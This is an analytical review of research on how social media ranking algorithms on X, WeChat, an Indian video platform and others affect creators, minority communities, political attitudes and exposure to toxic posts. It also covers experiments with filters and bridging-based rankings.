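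If ranking does affect what creators produce, giving each user exactly what she likes best can eventually leave some users with less of what they like. Lei Huang's MIT thesis, *Designing Sustainable Recommender Systems* (2025), makes this argument about less popular but still valuable creators. Cambridge Day, a local news site, reports his example of a university with 60 students and two courses that each need 30 students to stay open. If 31 students prefer branding and 29 prefer coding, giving everyone their first choice will close the coding course. Moving one student who only slightly prefers branding would save it for the other 29. *Algorithmic Attention and Content Creation on Social Media Platforms* reaches a similar conclusion from an economic model, in which the best mix includes some posts that aren't ideal for the viewers who receive them.

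Huang's algorithm directs extra views to creators according to how strongly they respond to attention and how much users as a whole would lose if they stopped creating. In a two-week test on WeChat with more than 25,000 creators, it made them 2.6% more likely to continue, and WeChat has since adopted it. Considering the total loss to users could help or hurt a minority. Someone who makes videos in a regional sign language would rank higher because she has few substitutes, but lower because she has few viewers.

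### What may follow for small communities

None of these experiments studied a marginalised community, so what follows is inference. Members of such a community often depend on one another for both posts and reactions. If a feed shows them fewer of each other's posts, they may get fewer reactions from each other and therefore post less.

The Twitter estimates give a rough idea of the size of this effect. Suppose a community of 200 people changes to a feed in which each member loses ten reactions from other members over two weeks. If losing a reaction reduces posting by as much as gaining one increases it, the community would write 84 fewer tweets under the researchers' preferred estimate and three fewer under the simpler one. If each member normally writes six tweets in two weeks, like the median user in the experiment, that is a loss of between 0.25% and 7%. The immediate harm would therefore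 probably be modest, though it could grow if each fall in posting led to a further fall in reactions.

A small community also has fewer people to replace anyone who stops posting. If one of four regular posters leaves a group for people with a rare illness, the group could lose a quarter of its posts, while a football forum with 4,000 posters would lose only a tiny share if one left. An average across all users would not show this difference. This is a reason to protect some network posts even if the average user would click on something else, especially posts from groups the user has joined, whose members may not be friends.

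More attention from strangers could replace the lost reactions, but that might not help the community. The Twitter study counted a reply as engagement whether it was kind or abusive, so it can't show how people respond to a boost that brings them mostly insults. Even friendly strangers may change what a community sees. If a deaf creator gets ten likes from hearing viewers for every like from a deaf viewer, she has a reason to make more videos that explain deafness to hearing people and fewer that give deaf people the news in sign language. Her reach would grow, but her original followers would get fewer of the videos they followed her for.

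## How X's ranking changes whom people follow

People can follow only the accounts they come across, so a feed that recommends strangers also influences whom they later follow. A rule that favours posts from people's networks may then favour accounts that an earlier ranking showed them. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found that seven weeks of the ranked feed changed whom American users of X followed, which changed what their chronological feeds contained.

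### Turning the ranking on and off

The researchers worked without X's help. Through the polling company YouGov, they recruited people who used X at least several times a month, and 4,965 completed the study. From July to September 2023, they paid each participant to use either the ranked For You feed or the chronological Following feed, assigned at random. About 85% said they had kept to their assigned feed always or most of the time.

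Before the study, 76% of participants had used For You, the default, and 24% had used Following. Gauthier and colleagues analysed these two groups separately to compare the effect of turning the ranking on with that of turning it off.

| Share of participants who | Used Following, stayed | Used Following, switched to For You | Used For You, stayed | Used For You, switched to Following |
|---|---|---|---|---|
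| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% | 80.5% | 78.9% |
| Thought the investigations of Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Had an unfavourable view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

Turning the ranking on raised engagement by 0.14 SD. It also made views on policy and current events slightly more conservative, by 0.12 SD. For example, participants gave more priority to inflation, immigration and crime. Most of the change came from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly moved. Turning the ranking off had no detectable effect on political views, and the 0.06 SD drop in engagement could be due to chance.

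On the three measures of opinion and following, the people who stayed on the Following feed differ from the other three groups, which are similar to one another and had all used For You at some point. This is what one would expect if the ranking's effects persist after a user turns it off.

### What the ranked feed showed

Several hundred participants installed a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts from both their For You and Following feeds. The median post had 933 likes in For You and 40 in Following. Posts from a small community rarely get hundreds of likes, so members who already follow one another may find far more of each other's posts in the chronological Following feed.

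The ranking also changed the kinds of accounts people saw. News organisations supplied 26.7% of posts in Following but 11.3% in For You. The share from political activists rose from 21.5% to 27.3%, and the share from entertainment accounts rose from 42.4% to 51.6%. Conservative posts rose from 14.6% to 17.1%, while liberal posts rose from 32.0% to 33.0%. The researchers didn't separate out news outlets that serve minorities. If the ranking treated a Black newspaper or a Deaf news service like other outlets, its followers would have missed many of its posts.

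### How a follow outlasts the ranking

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. For You shows a user posts by strangers, including conservative activists, and she follows some of them. When she later switches to Following, the ranking stops, but she still sees posts from the accounts she followed.

A few new follows can greatly change a chronological feed, because accounts that post often take up more of it. Suppose a user follows 180 accounts that each post once a day, then finds and follows 20 accounts through For You that each post ten times a day. The new accounts are a tenth of those she follows, but they supply 200 of the 380 daily posts in her Following feed, or 53%.

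In the experiment, people who switched from Following to For You followed more conservative activists (by 0.18 SD) than those who stayed on Following. They did not follow more news outlets or liberal accounts. At the end of the experiment, the chronological feeds of people who had switched held 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of those who had stayed. There had been no such difference before the experiment.

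People who had long used For You had presumably already followed such accounts. When they switched to Following, they saw more posts from news outlets, but the share of conservative posts did not change significantly. The same process could help explain why experiments with chronological feeds on Facebook and Instagram in 2020 found no effect on political attitudes.

The explanation is plausible but incomplete. The researchers never moved anyone onto the ranked feed and then off it again. Their evidence that its effects last comes from people who had chosen For You long before the study. The minority who chose Following were older, more often white and more interested in news. Adjusting for such differences didn't remove the asymmetry, but a trait the survey missed, such as a desire for control, might account for some of it. The researchers had follow lists for only 556 of the people who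 started on Following. They didn't randomise whom people followed, so they can't tell how much of the change in opinion came from new follows and how much from seven weeks of recommended posts.

### Which network to preserve

The experiment found no significant effect on wellbeing, which party people supported or how much they disliked the other party. It doesn't show whether its results differ for marginalised users. Gauthier and colleagues did not analyse the results by gender, and YouGov's gender question had no non-binary option. They merged seven racial categories into "other" and used race only as a control. They report no results by religion, sexuality or disability.

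A breakdown by race would have been too imprecise to help much. Only about 217 of the people who started on Following were not white, or roughly 110 on each feed. With groups that small, even an effect twice the average would be hard to tell from chance. The study also classified accounts by their politics, and a conservative account isn't necessarily hostile to minorities.

This process doesn't depend on politics, though. A gay teenager might find gay writers through For You, follow them and keep seeing their posts after he switches to Following. A woman who wears a hijab might follow a funny account that later starts mocking Muslims, and she would still see its posts in Following too. So a platform that promises to preserve a user's network has to decide which version to preserve. The accounts a user followed in their first week may be mostly classmates and celebrities, while their current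 list includes people the ranking introduced. Neither list is a neutral record of whom the user would have chosen, and returning to a chronological feed doesn't create one.

Even after ranking has influenced whom people follow, their follow lists can still be a better guide to their values than the ranking is. *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) reports the study that Stanford HAI described, in which X tended to amplify posts at odds with users' values. Posts from the accounts that users followed reflected their values, according to 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026). The researchers recruited participants using quotas for ethnicity and gender, but 404 Media reports differences only by party.

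### Who gained visibility before Twitter became X

The accounts that a ranking shows to the most people have the best chance of gaining followers. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* examines which accounts Twitter's ranking showed most widely in February 2023, shortly before Twitter became X. It uses data from a study of stated preferences that recorded the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 American users at the same time. Because 77% leaned left, most of the analysis covers 188 right-leaning users and 188 similar left-leaning ones.

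Elon Musk, who had bought Twitter four months earlier, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of these 376 people and in the ranked feeds of 179. Right-wing commentators such as Jack Posobiec also reached more people through the ranked feed. The Onion, the Associated Press and The New York Times were among the accounts that lost the most reach.

Participants followed about 61% of the accounts in their chronological feeds and 47% of those in their ranked feeds. Strangers appeared in the chronological feeds because someone the participant followed had reposted them. In the ranked feeds, the system could also select strangers itself.

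The ranked feeds leaned further right than the accounts people followed. Among Democrats, about 7% of followed accounts leaned right, compared with 14% of the accounts in their ranked feeds. Among Republicans, the figures were 50% and 57%. This comparison doesn't show how much of the increase came from accounts they didn't follow and how much from favouring some followed accounts over others.

Political leaning may not have been the direct cause. Accounts gained visibility if Musk had replied to them or reposted them, or if they often posted tweets that stirred up conflict. They lost visibility if they posted more about politics and social issues or included more links. Once the researchers accounted for these differences, right-leaning accounts had no additional gain, but left-leaning accounts still lost visibility. These are correlations, and Musk may have replied to accounts that were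 already becoming popular.

If these patterns reflect how the ranking worked, it would disadvantage many community organisations that post calmly about social issues and include links, such as a disability group that explains a change to benefits and links to the claim form. But the analysis can't confirm that such groups lost visibility, because it left out accounts that fewer than three of the 376 people followed, which would exclude most small community accounts. It also classified accounts by politics and verification, but gave no results by the race, gender or disability of the people who ran them. A language model labelled which tweets stirred up conflict, so a racist post and an angry post against racism could both count as agitating.

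### Followed accounts and strangers in X's code

X added working weights to its more recent ranking code on 13 August 2026, according to *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* (Antipov, 2026). In these weights, a predicted follow counts for 4, eight times as much as a like. The ranking therefore favours posts that are likely to make a user follow someone new, and changing people's networks is one of its explicit aims.

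X multiplies the scores of strangers' posts by 0.75, so a stranger's post must score more than a third higher than a followed account's post to rank above it. This is a small disadvantage for a post that already has thousands of replies and likes.

The advantage is much greater when two people follow each other. If a user has a 2% chance of replying to an original post, JOPR's reading of the August code implies these contributions to the post's score.

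| Relationship to the author | Calculation | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| They follow each other | 0.02 × 20 | 0.40 |
| Only the user follows the author | 0.02 × 5 | 0.10 |
| The user doesn't follow the author | 0.02 × 5 × 0.75 | 0.075 |

The ranking thus treats an author who doesn't follow the user back much more like a stranger than like a friend. This matters for a helpline or support organisation with 20,000 followers, which can't follow them all back. A person with a rare illness may rely on such an account more than on any friend, but it wouldn't get the larger bonus in her feed.

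The published code is limited evidence of how X ranks posts. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published* doubts that releasing part of the code makes the ranking clear, partly because it remains unclear how the Grok AI model helps choose posts. The weights show how much a predicted reply counts, but not whose posts the model predicts a user will answer. Social Media Today notes that X published only part of its code in 2023 and then failed to update it as Musk had promised.

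With the August release, X also began testing a tool that shows users any labels that might limit the visibility of their account or recent posts. This could help creators who suspect suppression. But X offered the test only to a random selection of eligible accounts at least a year old, and a post without any label can still lose reach because of a low score.

### The boost for mutual followers

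X introduced this bonus in July 2026 to make replies feel less like what Nikita Bier, then its head of product, had called a "battleground". He said the ranking had been missing data on mutual follows. Hutchinson thought it odd that X needed the correction, since following someone is already an explicit request to see their posts.

The study by Epstein and colleagues suggests why the change might help. Replies made up only 6.8% of participants' interactions, but they often went to posts that conflicted with the participants' values. Epstein told 404 Media that the algorithm seemed to learn more from replies than from more common actions, and so showed people more of what had angered them. Replies to friends are more likely than replies to strangers to be part of a conversation rather than an argument, so raising the weight only for friends gives conversations more influence.

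Bier, whom 404 Media described as X's former head of product, responded to the study in August. He said that giving the reply prediction a "15x boost" for friends' posts had reduced ragebait (posts that provoke angry replies) by an order of magnitude. He gave no data and didn't explain how X had measured ragebait. His description also doesn't match JOPR's reading of the code, in which the bonus adds 15 to the weight rather than multiplying it by 15.

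The only other figure comes from a single user, the blogger thezvi, who reported in *Twitter Thoughts For You* that posts from people he followed had risen from 27% to 37% of the first 300 items in his For You feed. One person's feed can change for many reasons, and the count included everyone he followed, whether or not they followed him back. He also wrote that there were people he should now be following "under the new regime". If other users react the same way, the ranking change will affect whom they follow as well as the order of the posts they see.

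X has published no results for marginalised users, but the change could suit a close community whose members already follow one another. Because a mutual follow requires both people's agreement, someone who follows a trans woman to harass her gains nothing from the bonus unless she follows back.

The same bonus could expose people who follow their relatives or classmates out of politeness. Bier described the change as boosting the visibility of "your posts to your mutuals", and for a closeted teenager, those mutuals may be the people he least wants to see his posts. He could unfollow them, but they might notice and ask why.

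## Two experiments that reduced hostile posts

X boosts posts from mutual followers, whatever the posts contain. A platform that wants to protect minorities can also act on hostile posts directly, and two experiments tested what happens when people see fewer of them. On an Indian platform, replacing personalised ranking with random posts reduced exposure to hateful posts but made people use the platform much less. In the United States, people became more anxious, depressed and lonely when a filter hid toxic posts from their feeds.

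### A random feed on an Indian platform

Kalra (2025), in *Hate in the Time of Algorithms*, studied a platform she calls TipTop. It grew quickly after India banned TikTok in 2020 and has about 200 million users. They scroll through images and videos, many of them greetings or devotional posts, and forward some to friends on WhatsApp. They rarely follow one another, so nearly everything they see is a recommended post.

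In February 2023, TipTop switched off personalised ranking for 2 million randomly chosen users and kept it for 6 million others. TipTop's ranking relies on a list of numbers for each user, as does X's search for strangers' posts. For the 2 million, TipTop replaced this list every day with random numbers close to the average user's. Kalra analysed the first month of data from 231,814 active users of the Hindi version, about 70% of whom were men.

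Treated users, who got a random feed, tended to see more posts about Hindu deities, probably because a random draw reflects what the majority posts. A Muslim user whose past activity had led the system to show her Ramadan greetings might have seen fewer of them. However, the posts treated users saw had about 101,000 views on average, compared with 242,000 for the other group, so the change also gave less popular authors more reach.

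### How Kalra identified hateful posts

Kalra extracted the written text from about 20 million posts and scored it with Perspective, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit. Perspective estimates, on a scale from 0 to 1, how likely people are to find a comment so rude or disrespectful that they would leave the discussion. Kalra counted every post that scored above 0.2 as toxic. This method misses hatred that appears only in speech or pictures.

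"Toxic" is also much broader than hatred of minorities. Perspective flags sexist and homophobic posts too, and its definition would cover plain rudeness. To get closer to measuring hatred of Muslims, Kalra repeated the analysis on political posts, because most of the toxic ones were anti-Muslim. People also saw and shared fewer toxic political posts, but the main result, a 27% fall in exposure, covers toxic posts of every kind.

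The classifier, Perspective, made many mistakes. Kalra compared its labels with those of Hindi-reading students and found an F1 score of 0.39. F1 combines the share of flagged posts that are toxic with the share of toxic posts that the classifier flags. If Perspective flagged 80% of toxic posts, for example, an F1 score of 0.39 would mean that only about 26% of the posts it flagged were toxic. A cut-off of 0.3 gave a better F1 score, 0.46, but Kalra chose 0.2 to miss fewer toxic posts.

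These errors probably didn't cause the difference between the two groups, because TipTop assigned users at random and other cut-offs gave similar results. But they make it hard to know how much exposure to real hatred fell.

### Why exposure fell by 27%

| Average per user in the first month | Personalised ranking | Random posts | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts viewed | 246.7 | 211.2 | −14% |
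| Toxic posts viewed | 18.8 | 13.8 | −27% |
| Posts shared | 18.4 | 12.0 | −35% |
| Toxic posts shared | 0.47 | 0.38 | −20% |

Treated users saw fewer toxic posts partly because they saw fewer posts of any kind. The number of toxic posts they saw fell from 18.8 to 13.8. If the share of toxic posts had stayed the same, the 14% drop in viewing would have reduced the number to 16.1, which is about half of the fall. The rest came from a lower share of toxic posts.

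The abstract of *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* goes further and attributes the fall mainly to lower use by people who were more interested in toxic posts. This could still be right, because when the people with the most toxic feeds reduce their use the most, the toxic share of posts seen by the whole group falls even if nobody's own feed improves.

Kalra (2026) gave the same 27% figure and explanation in *Algorithmic Drivers of Online Behaviour*, a talk at Oxford in February. Kalra's CV still listed the study as a working paper in April.

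The average combines opposite effects on different users. Kalra divided people into fifths by how much of their feed had been toxic before the experiment. In the top fifth, people with personalised ranking saw 38 toxic posts in the month, and those with random posts saw 49% fewer. In the bottom fifth, people with personalised ranking saw 10, and those with random posts saw 13. Personalised ranking had been showing more toxic posts to people who engaged with them and fewer to people who didn't.

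This is a serious drawback for minorities. A Muslim user who had always scrolled past anti-Muslim posts might see more of them once the ranking stopped. Kalra can't show whether this happened, because the user characteristics she describes include gender, age and location but not religion or caste.

Time on TipTop also fell by 35%, or about two and a half hours a month. Kalra estimates that giving everyone random posts would cost TipTop about 4 million rupees (less than $50,000) in advertising revenue in the first month. That seems small for a platform with 200 million users, so the lost time would probably worry the company more.

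### Why people shared more of the toxic posts they found

Treated users shared 35% fewer posts overall but only 20% fewer toxic ones. Those in the top fifth saw 49% fewer toxic posts and shared 34% fewer, so their rate of sharing the toxic posts they saw rose by about 29%.

Kalra's explanation is that treated users' tastes hadn't changed. Someone who sends his cousins an anti-Muslim joke every Friday may still want to send one when his feed contains fewer, and he will be less choosy. Treated users did search more, but posts found by searching made up only 0.004% of shares, so searching can't explain much. Most people must have shared a larger fraction of the toxic posts in their feeds.

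A survey of more than 8,000 users found no difference in political attitudes between the groups, which supports the idea that tastes stayed the same. In the same survey, treated users who had previously seen the most toxic posts reported spending more time on other platforms, though the evidence for this is weaker (p = 0.06). This suggests that they may have seen elsewhere some of the hatred they no longer saw on TipTop.

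The fall in sharing could matter more to minorities than the fall in viewing, because a forwarded post reaches people who never chose to see it. But sharing fell by only about one toxic post a month for every eleven users. Kalra couldn't observe what happened to posts once they reached WhatsApp.

### What Kalra's model predicts

Kalra couldn't test a policy aimed only at people with a taste for toxic posts, because TipTop wanted to appear politically neutral. She simulated one instead, using a model in which

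s = q^θ × p^(1 − θ)

Here s is the proportion of toxic posts among those a user shares, q is the proportion in his feed, and p is the proportion that matches his own taste. The exponent θ measures how much the feed influences him, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (completely), and Kalra estimates it at 0.16. If a user's taste is for 10% toxic posts and the platform reduces the proportion in his feed from 10% to 5%, toxic posts would still make up about 9% of what he shares.

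In the simulations, random posts replace part of the feed for people whose taste for toxic posts is above average. When they replace 60% of it, toxic sharing falls mainly because these people share different things, and the platform loses little activity. When they replace 80% or more, toxic sharing falls further, but mainly because these people use the platform less. A partly random feed for these users might therefore reduce toxic sharing somewhat without driving them to other apps, and it wouldn't show more toxic posts to everyone else.

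The model makes the strong assumption that before the experiment each user's feed contained exactly the share of toxic posts they wanted. This rules out the possibility that the feed was showing people more toxic posts than they wanted. The estimate of 0.16 also comes from one month, so it is little help in judging whether years of ranking had helped to form those tastes.

### Hiding toxic posts from Americans

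In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) removed hostile posts from feeds that the platforms had already ranked. They asked Americans to install a browser extension that could hide posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. For a randomly chosen 60% of participants, it hid everything that Perspective scored above 0.33. For half of these people, it also hid language that treated opponents as inferior or less than human, but this addition made no detectable difference to the results. Of the remaining 40%, half had a similar proportion of posts hidden at random and half had nothing hidden.

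Toxic posts and comments made up 7.75% of what people saw without the filter and 0.05% with it. But the filter worked only on computers, and participants did roughly 40% of their Facebook browsing on other devices.

The analysis covers 664 people who answered standard questionnaires about anxiety and depression before the experiment and again six weeks later. People with the filter got worse by 0.15 SD compared with the other participants (95% confidence interval about 0.05 to 0.25). This was a rise of 0.7 points on the anxiety scale, which runs from 0 to 21.

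The share of people with at least moderate symptoms of anxiety or depression rose by 12 percentage points, from about 32%. This is more than one would expect if everyone's score had risen by about a point, so chance may have inflated the increase.

Hiding random posts had no detectable effect, so the harm didn't come simply from gaps in the feed. People with the filter were also no more likely than the others to report a change in their experience of social media, so they were unlikely to be reacting to the idea of being in an experiment.

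However, random hiding controls only for roughly how many posts were removed, not for how interesting they were. Toxic posts probably include some of the liveliest arguments in a feed, while a random selection will include many dull posts. Hiding equally absorbing friendly posts might have done just as much harm, but the experiment didn't test this.

The size of the effect is another reason for caution. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which giving up Facebook for four weeks improved wellbeing by 0.09 SD. It would be surprising if hiding one post in twelve harmed people more than leaving Facebook helped them. They reply that leaving a platform has both good and bad effects, which partly cancel out. This is possible, but an effect this large needs replicating.

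### Whether hostile posts carry news of friends

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter harmed people by weakening their social connections. A hostile post can also contain news about someone the user knows. For example, a woman's cousin might write an abusive post about the closure of the hospital where the cousin's mother is a patient. If the filter hid the post, the woman would avoid the abuse but might not learn that her aunt was ill.

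The most direct evidence is that loneliness rose by 0.34 SD among people with the filter, a result that remained significant after correcting for the number of outcomes tested. Anger and the fear of missing out hardly changed. Beliefs about the prevalence of discrimination also hardly changed, so the filter doesn't seem to have made people see the world as kinder.

The harm also varied in ways that fit the explanation. It was 0.11 SD greater for each SD increase in the share of a user's feed that came from peers. It was 0.17 SD for people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD for those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD for those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than around friends.

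Symptoms also rose more among Democrats (0.19 SD) and Republicans (0.16 SD) than among independents (0.03 SD). On Facebook, 48% of the toxic political posts shown to people with a party preference favoured their own side, 11% favoured the other, and the rest were unclear. The filter therefore often hid angry posts by people's political allies. This could be particularly harmful to a minority under political attack. When a government restricts trans people's healthcare, for example, the angriest posts in a trans woman's feed may come from friends who are defending her.

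The evidence for this explanation is weaker than the evidence that symptoms rose. The 0.34 SD gap in loneliness comes from 171 people, because the researchers added the loneliness questions too late for the six-week survey in the first of two rounds. In that round they could compare loneliness only at twelve weeks, when the gap was 0.07 SD and could easily have been due to chance. Across both rounds combined, the gap was 0.21 SD.

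The researchers also used the term "peers" loosely, identifying them by how many participants saw an account's posts, how much engagement those posts usually got and whether the account was verified. A stranger with a small following could therefore count as a peer, so the result doesn't show that the harm came from losing network posts in particular. The result covers 431 people whose share of peers was not randomly assigned, so those with many peers in their feeds may have differed in other ways. The study also didn't examine whether people with the filter replied to their friends less, which would have been a more direct test of community cohesion.

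### Participants who dropped out

The main analysis leaves out more than half of the 1,394 people who enrolled, because they didn't complete the six-week survey or recorded no activity with the extension. Participants dropped out at similar rates with and without the filter, so there is little sign that it drove away the people it helped, which would have been a serious problem. Giving more weight to the kinds of people who tended to drop out also made little difference to the results.

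Different kinds of people may have left each group even though the dropout rates were similar, and these checks can't detect differences the researchers didn't measure. Still, the results were similar during the 2024 election campaign and in the summer of 2025. Symptoms were still 0.13 SD higher at twelve weeks, although this estimate is less precise. So there is reasonable evidence that the filter made these participants feel worse, but it's less certain how much worse, or why.

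### When a filter mistakes friendship for abuse

Perspective's score is meant to predict the share of people who would call a post toxic. The American filter hid everything above 0.33, so it would have hidden a post that scored 0.4 even though about 60% of people would presumably have found it acceptable. Some of what it removed may have been swearing, teasing and heated but friendly argument. Losing such posts could also explain why people became lonelier, and why the harm was greater for people with more peers in their feeds. If so, a more accurate filter might do less harm. It wouldn't help if people were instead missing news in posts that really were hostile.

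Such mistakes could fall most heavily on minorities. A classifier trained on the reactions of people who don't know how a group talks can learn to misread that group. It might flag a gay man who greets a friend with a reclaimed slur, or a Dalit woman who quotes an insult to condemn it. Suppose a Black user's feed contains 100 harmless posts from Black friends and 100 from white friends, and the filter hides 12 of the posts from Black friends and 4 of those from white friends. A tool meant to protect her would then weaken her ties to her own community. If the platform applied the filter to everyone, her Black friends would also lose more reach than her white friends.

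These experiments can't show how often this happens. Kalra checked the classifier against human judgements of posts in general, and neither study reports error rates for posts by Muslims, Dalits, Black Americans or LGBTQ+ users. Before introducing a filter, a platform could check this by asking members of each group to label a sample of posts from their own feeds.

### What the targets of abuse might gain

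Neither experiment measured how filtering affects the people whom hostile posts attack. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues acknowledge this and don't argue against moderation. They cite strong evidence that reducing the supply of hateful posts can reduce hate crimes offline, a benefit that a survey of people with filtered feeds would not measure.

Most participants were probably bystanders to most of the posts the filter hid. Someone like Aleena, the Dalit poet who received thousands of hateful comments, might feel much better if she didn't have to read them. But she might also feel less safe, because she could no longer see which threats mentioned her home town. A filter on her own feed wouldn't reduce hostile visibility, since the same people would still see her posts.

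The results by race and gender are inconclusive. The effect on anxiety and depression didn't differ detectably by sex, age, education, income or whether participants were white. The researchers also report results for a "minority" group, which appears to include everyone except white men. In this group, the filter's effect on loneliness was 0.24 SD greater, and its effect on how common people thought discrimination was 0.14 SD greater. But these are two of 56 such comparisons, six of which are significant at the lenient threshold of p < 0.10, about as many as chance would produce. The study gives no results by religion, sexuality or disability.

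Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could cover toxic posts with a warning that users can click past, let people choose how strict their filter is, or filter posts from peers more lightly than posts from public figures. Lighter filtering of peers would suit someone whose friends swear a lot, but it would fail a gay teenager whose classmates abuse him. Letting him choose a stricter filter would suit him better, provided it didn't also hide his friends' posts. Platforms could also rank toxic posts lower without hiding them, as a Bluesky experiment described by Northwestern University (2026) did alongside other changes.

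Kalra's experiment might eventually help to test whether hostile posts matter mainly because they carry news of friends. TipTop's users hardly know the people whose posts they see, so if this explanation is right, seeing fewer hostile posts there should do little harm. In *Algorithmic Drivers of Behavior on Social Media*, Kalra (2023) planned to measure users' wellbeing. She later collected survey answers about their mental health, but in her 2025 paper she leaves these for future work. Even with those answers, it would be hard to separate the effect of seeing fewer toxic posts from the effect of losing a personalised feed. A better test for marginalised users would recruit people who regularly receive abuse, give half of them a filter, and ask after several months whether they felt safer, posted more and were still in touch with their friends.

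## Ranking for goals other than engagement

A filter removes the worst posts but leaves the rest ranked by engagement. A platform can instead rank posts for a different goal. Researchers have tried ranking by what users say they want to see, by the posts' appeal across political lines, by how extreme the authors are and by the values the posts express. All four projects recruited Americans, and none was designed around a marginalised group.

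### Asking users about each tweet

In February 2023, Milli, Carroll and colleagues surveyed 806 Twitter users for *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (2023). *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* later analysed the same users' feeds. About half the users were men, and most leaned Democratic. For the survey, the researchers collected the first ten tweets from each person's ranked feed and the first ten from their chronological feed, then showed the person all the tweets in random order. They asked about each tweet, including whether the person wanted to be shown tweets like it, and scored "yes" as 1, "indifferent" as 0 and "no" as −1.

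Users rated tweets in the ranked feed slightly higher overall than those in the chronological feed (by 0.06 SD), but they rated the ranked feed's political tweets lower (by 0.18 SD). Among political tweets, 62% in the ranked feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility to the other political side, compared with 38%.

Milli and colleagues then simulated a feed based on stated preferences. They took the ten highest-rated of each person's 20 or so tweets, breaking ties at random. If someone said yes to seven tweets, was indifferent to eight and said no to five, this feed would contain the seven and three of the eight chosen at random.

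The simulated feed, based on what people said they wanted, was less angry and hostile than Twitter's ranked one, but mainly because it dropped tweets from the other political side, which made it more one-sided. It showed less hostility towards the reader's own side and about as much towards the other side.

When the researchers broke ties in stated preference in favour of tweets without hostility to the other side, the feed satisfied stated preferences just as well, was much less divisive and avoided reinforcing echo chambers. But they had only about 20 tweets per person to rank, and Twitter had chosen half of them for engagement. A platform could draw on many more, including civil posts from the other side.

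The study's groups were the political left and right, but the same pattern could affect minorities. A Muslim woman who says she doesn't want to see insults against Muslims would see fewer of them, while people who enjoy those insults could keep saying they want them. Minority users' posts might still be shown to fewer hostile people. A man who would write a furious reply to a Dalit poet may say, if asked, that he doesn't want to see such poems. Ranking based on his answer would count that against showing him another, whereas engagement-based ranking treats his likely reply as a reason to show it. Asking wouldn't help with people who enjoy jeering at such posts and say they want to see them.

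Platforms can't ask users about every post, so they would have to predict most answers from a sample. If a platform collected 5,000 answers a day and a minority made up 0.5% of its users, only about 25 answers would come from that minority. Predictions for people in the minority would then depend heavily on other users' answers.

### Two ways to compute bridging

Bridging means favouring posts that appeal to people on both sides of a divide. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions that work quite differently.

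The first, Diverse Approval, is closer to the usual meaning. A language model rated each post from 1 to 5 for how "valuable, interesting, and engaging" an average Republican would find it, and did the same for an average Democrat. The post's score was the lower of the two:

bridging score = min(R, D)

A post qualified if its bridging score, the lower of its Republican and Democratic ratings, was at least 3. For example, a post rated 5 by Republicans and 2 by Democrats has the same 3.5 average as one rated 3 and 4, but their bridging scores are 2 and 3, so only the second qualifies. The ratings were the model's guesses about what party members would think, and the researchers didn't systematically check them.

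The second version judges a post's tone. It uses newer scores from Perspective, the classifier behind both of the experiments on hostile posts, for reasoning, personal stories, affinity, compassion, respect and curiosity. A ranking called Uprank Bridging simply orders posts by the average of these six scores, B. A variant, Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic, also subtracts points:

score = B − ½P − ½T

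T is the average of the scores for toxicity, insults, threats and attacks on someone's identity. P covers fearmongering, stereotyping and a combined score for scapegoating, moral outrage and "alienation". A post that one party entirely disagrees with can still score well under this formula if it is thoughtful and polite.

### Five rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit

Stray and colleagues compared these three rankings with two others. Challenging Stereotypes replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes or otherwise mixed agreement with disagreement. Add News inserted posts from 95 news outlets, up to 15% of the total. Google's Jigsaw, which makes Perspective, partly funded the tests of the two rankings that use it.

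The analysis covers 9,386 people who installed a browser extension and kept it for at least a week. The extension altered feeds on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025, but only on computers. A control group of 2,729 kept the platforms' usual rankings.

The main aim was to reduce affective polarisation, which is how much more warmly people feel towards their own party than towards the other. Across all five rankings, it fell by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap in warmth towards the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points from roughly 40 on a 100-point scale, though the evidence for that figure alone is weaker (p < 0.10).

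| Ranking | Polarisation (SD) | User experience (SD) | Facebook (minutes a day) | X (minutes a day) | Reddit (minutes a day) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | −0.015 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | −0.042 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
| Diverse Approval | −0.011 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
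| Add News | −0.044 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |

Only the two falls of more than 0.04 SD are statistically distinguishable from zero. Diverse Approval, the ranking based on approval from both parties, had the smallest estimated effect. But Stafford reports in *Another algorithm is possible* that Jonathan Stray has said the experiment was too small to tell the five rankings apart.

All the effects on polarisation are tiny. Stray and colleagues think they would be larger if a platform changed everyone's feed, including on phones, because people who post would then adapt to the new ranking. This is plausible, but the experiment couldn't test it. The effect may also depend on the platform. Among participants who hadn't used X in the two weeks before their feeds changed, polarisation fell by only 0.015 SD, which could be due to chance.

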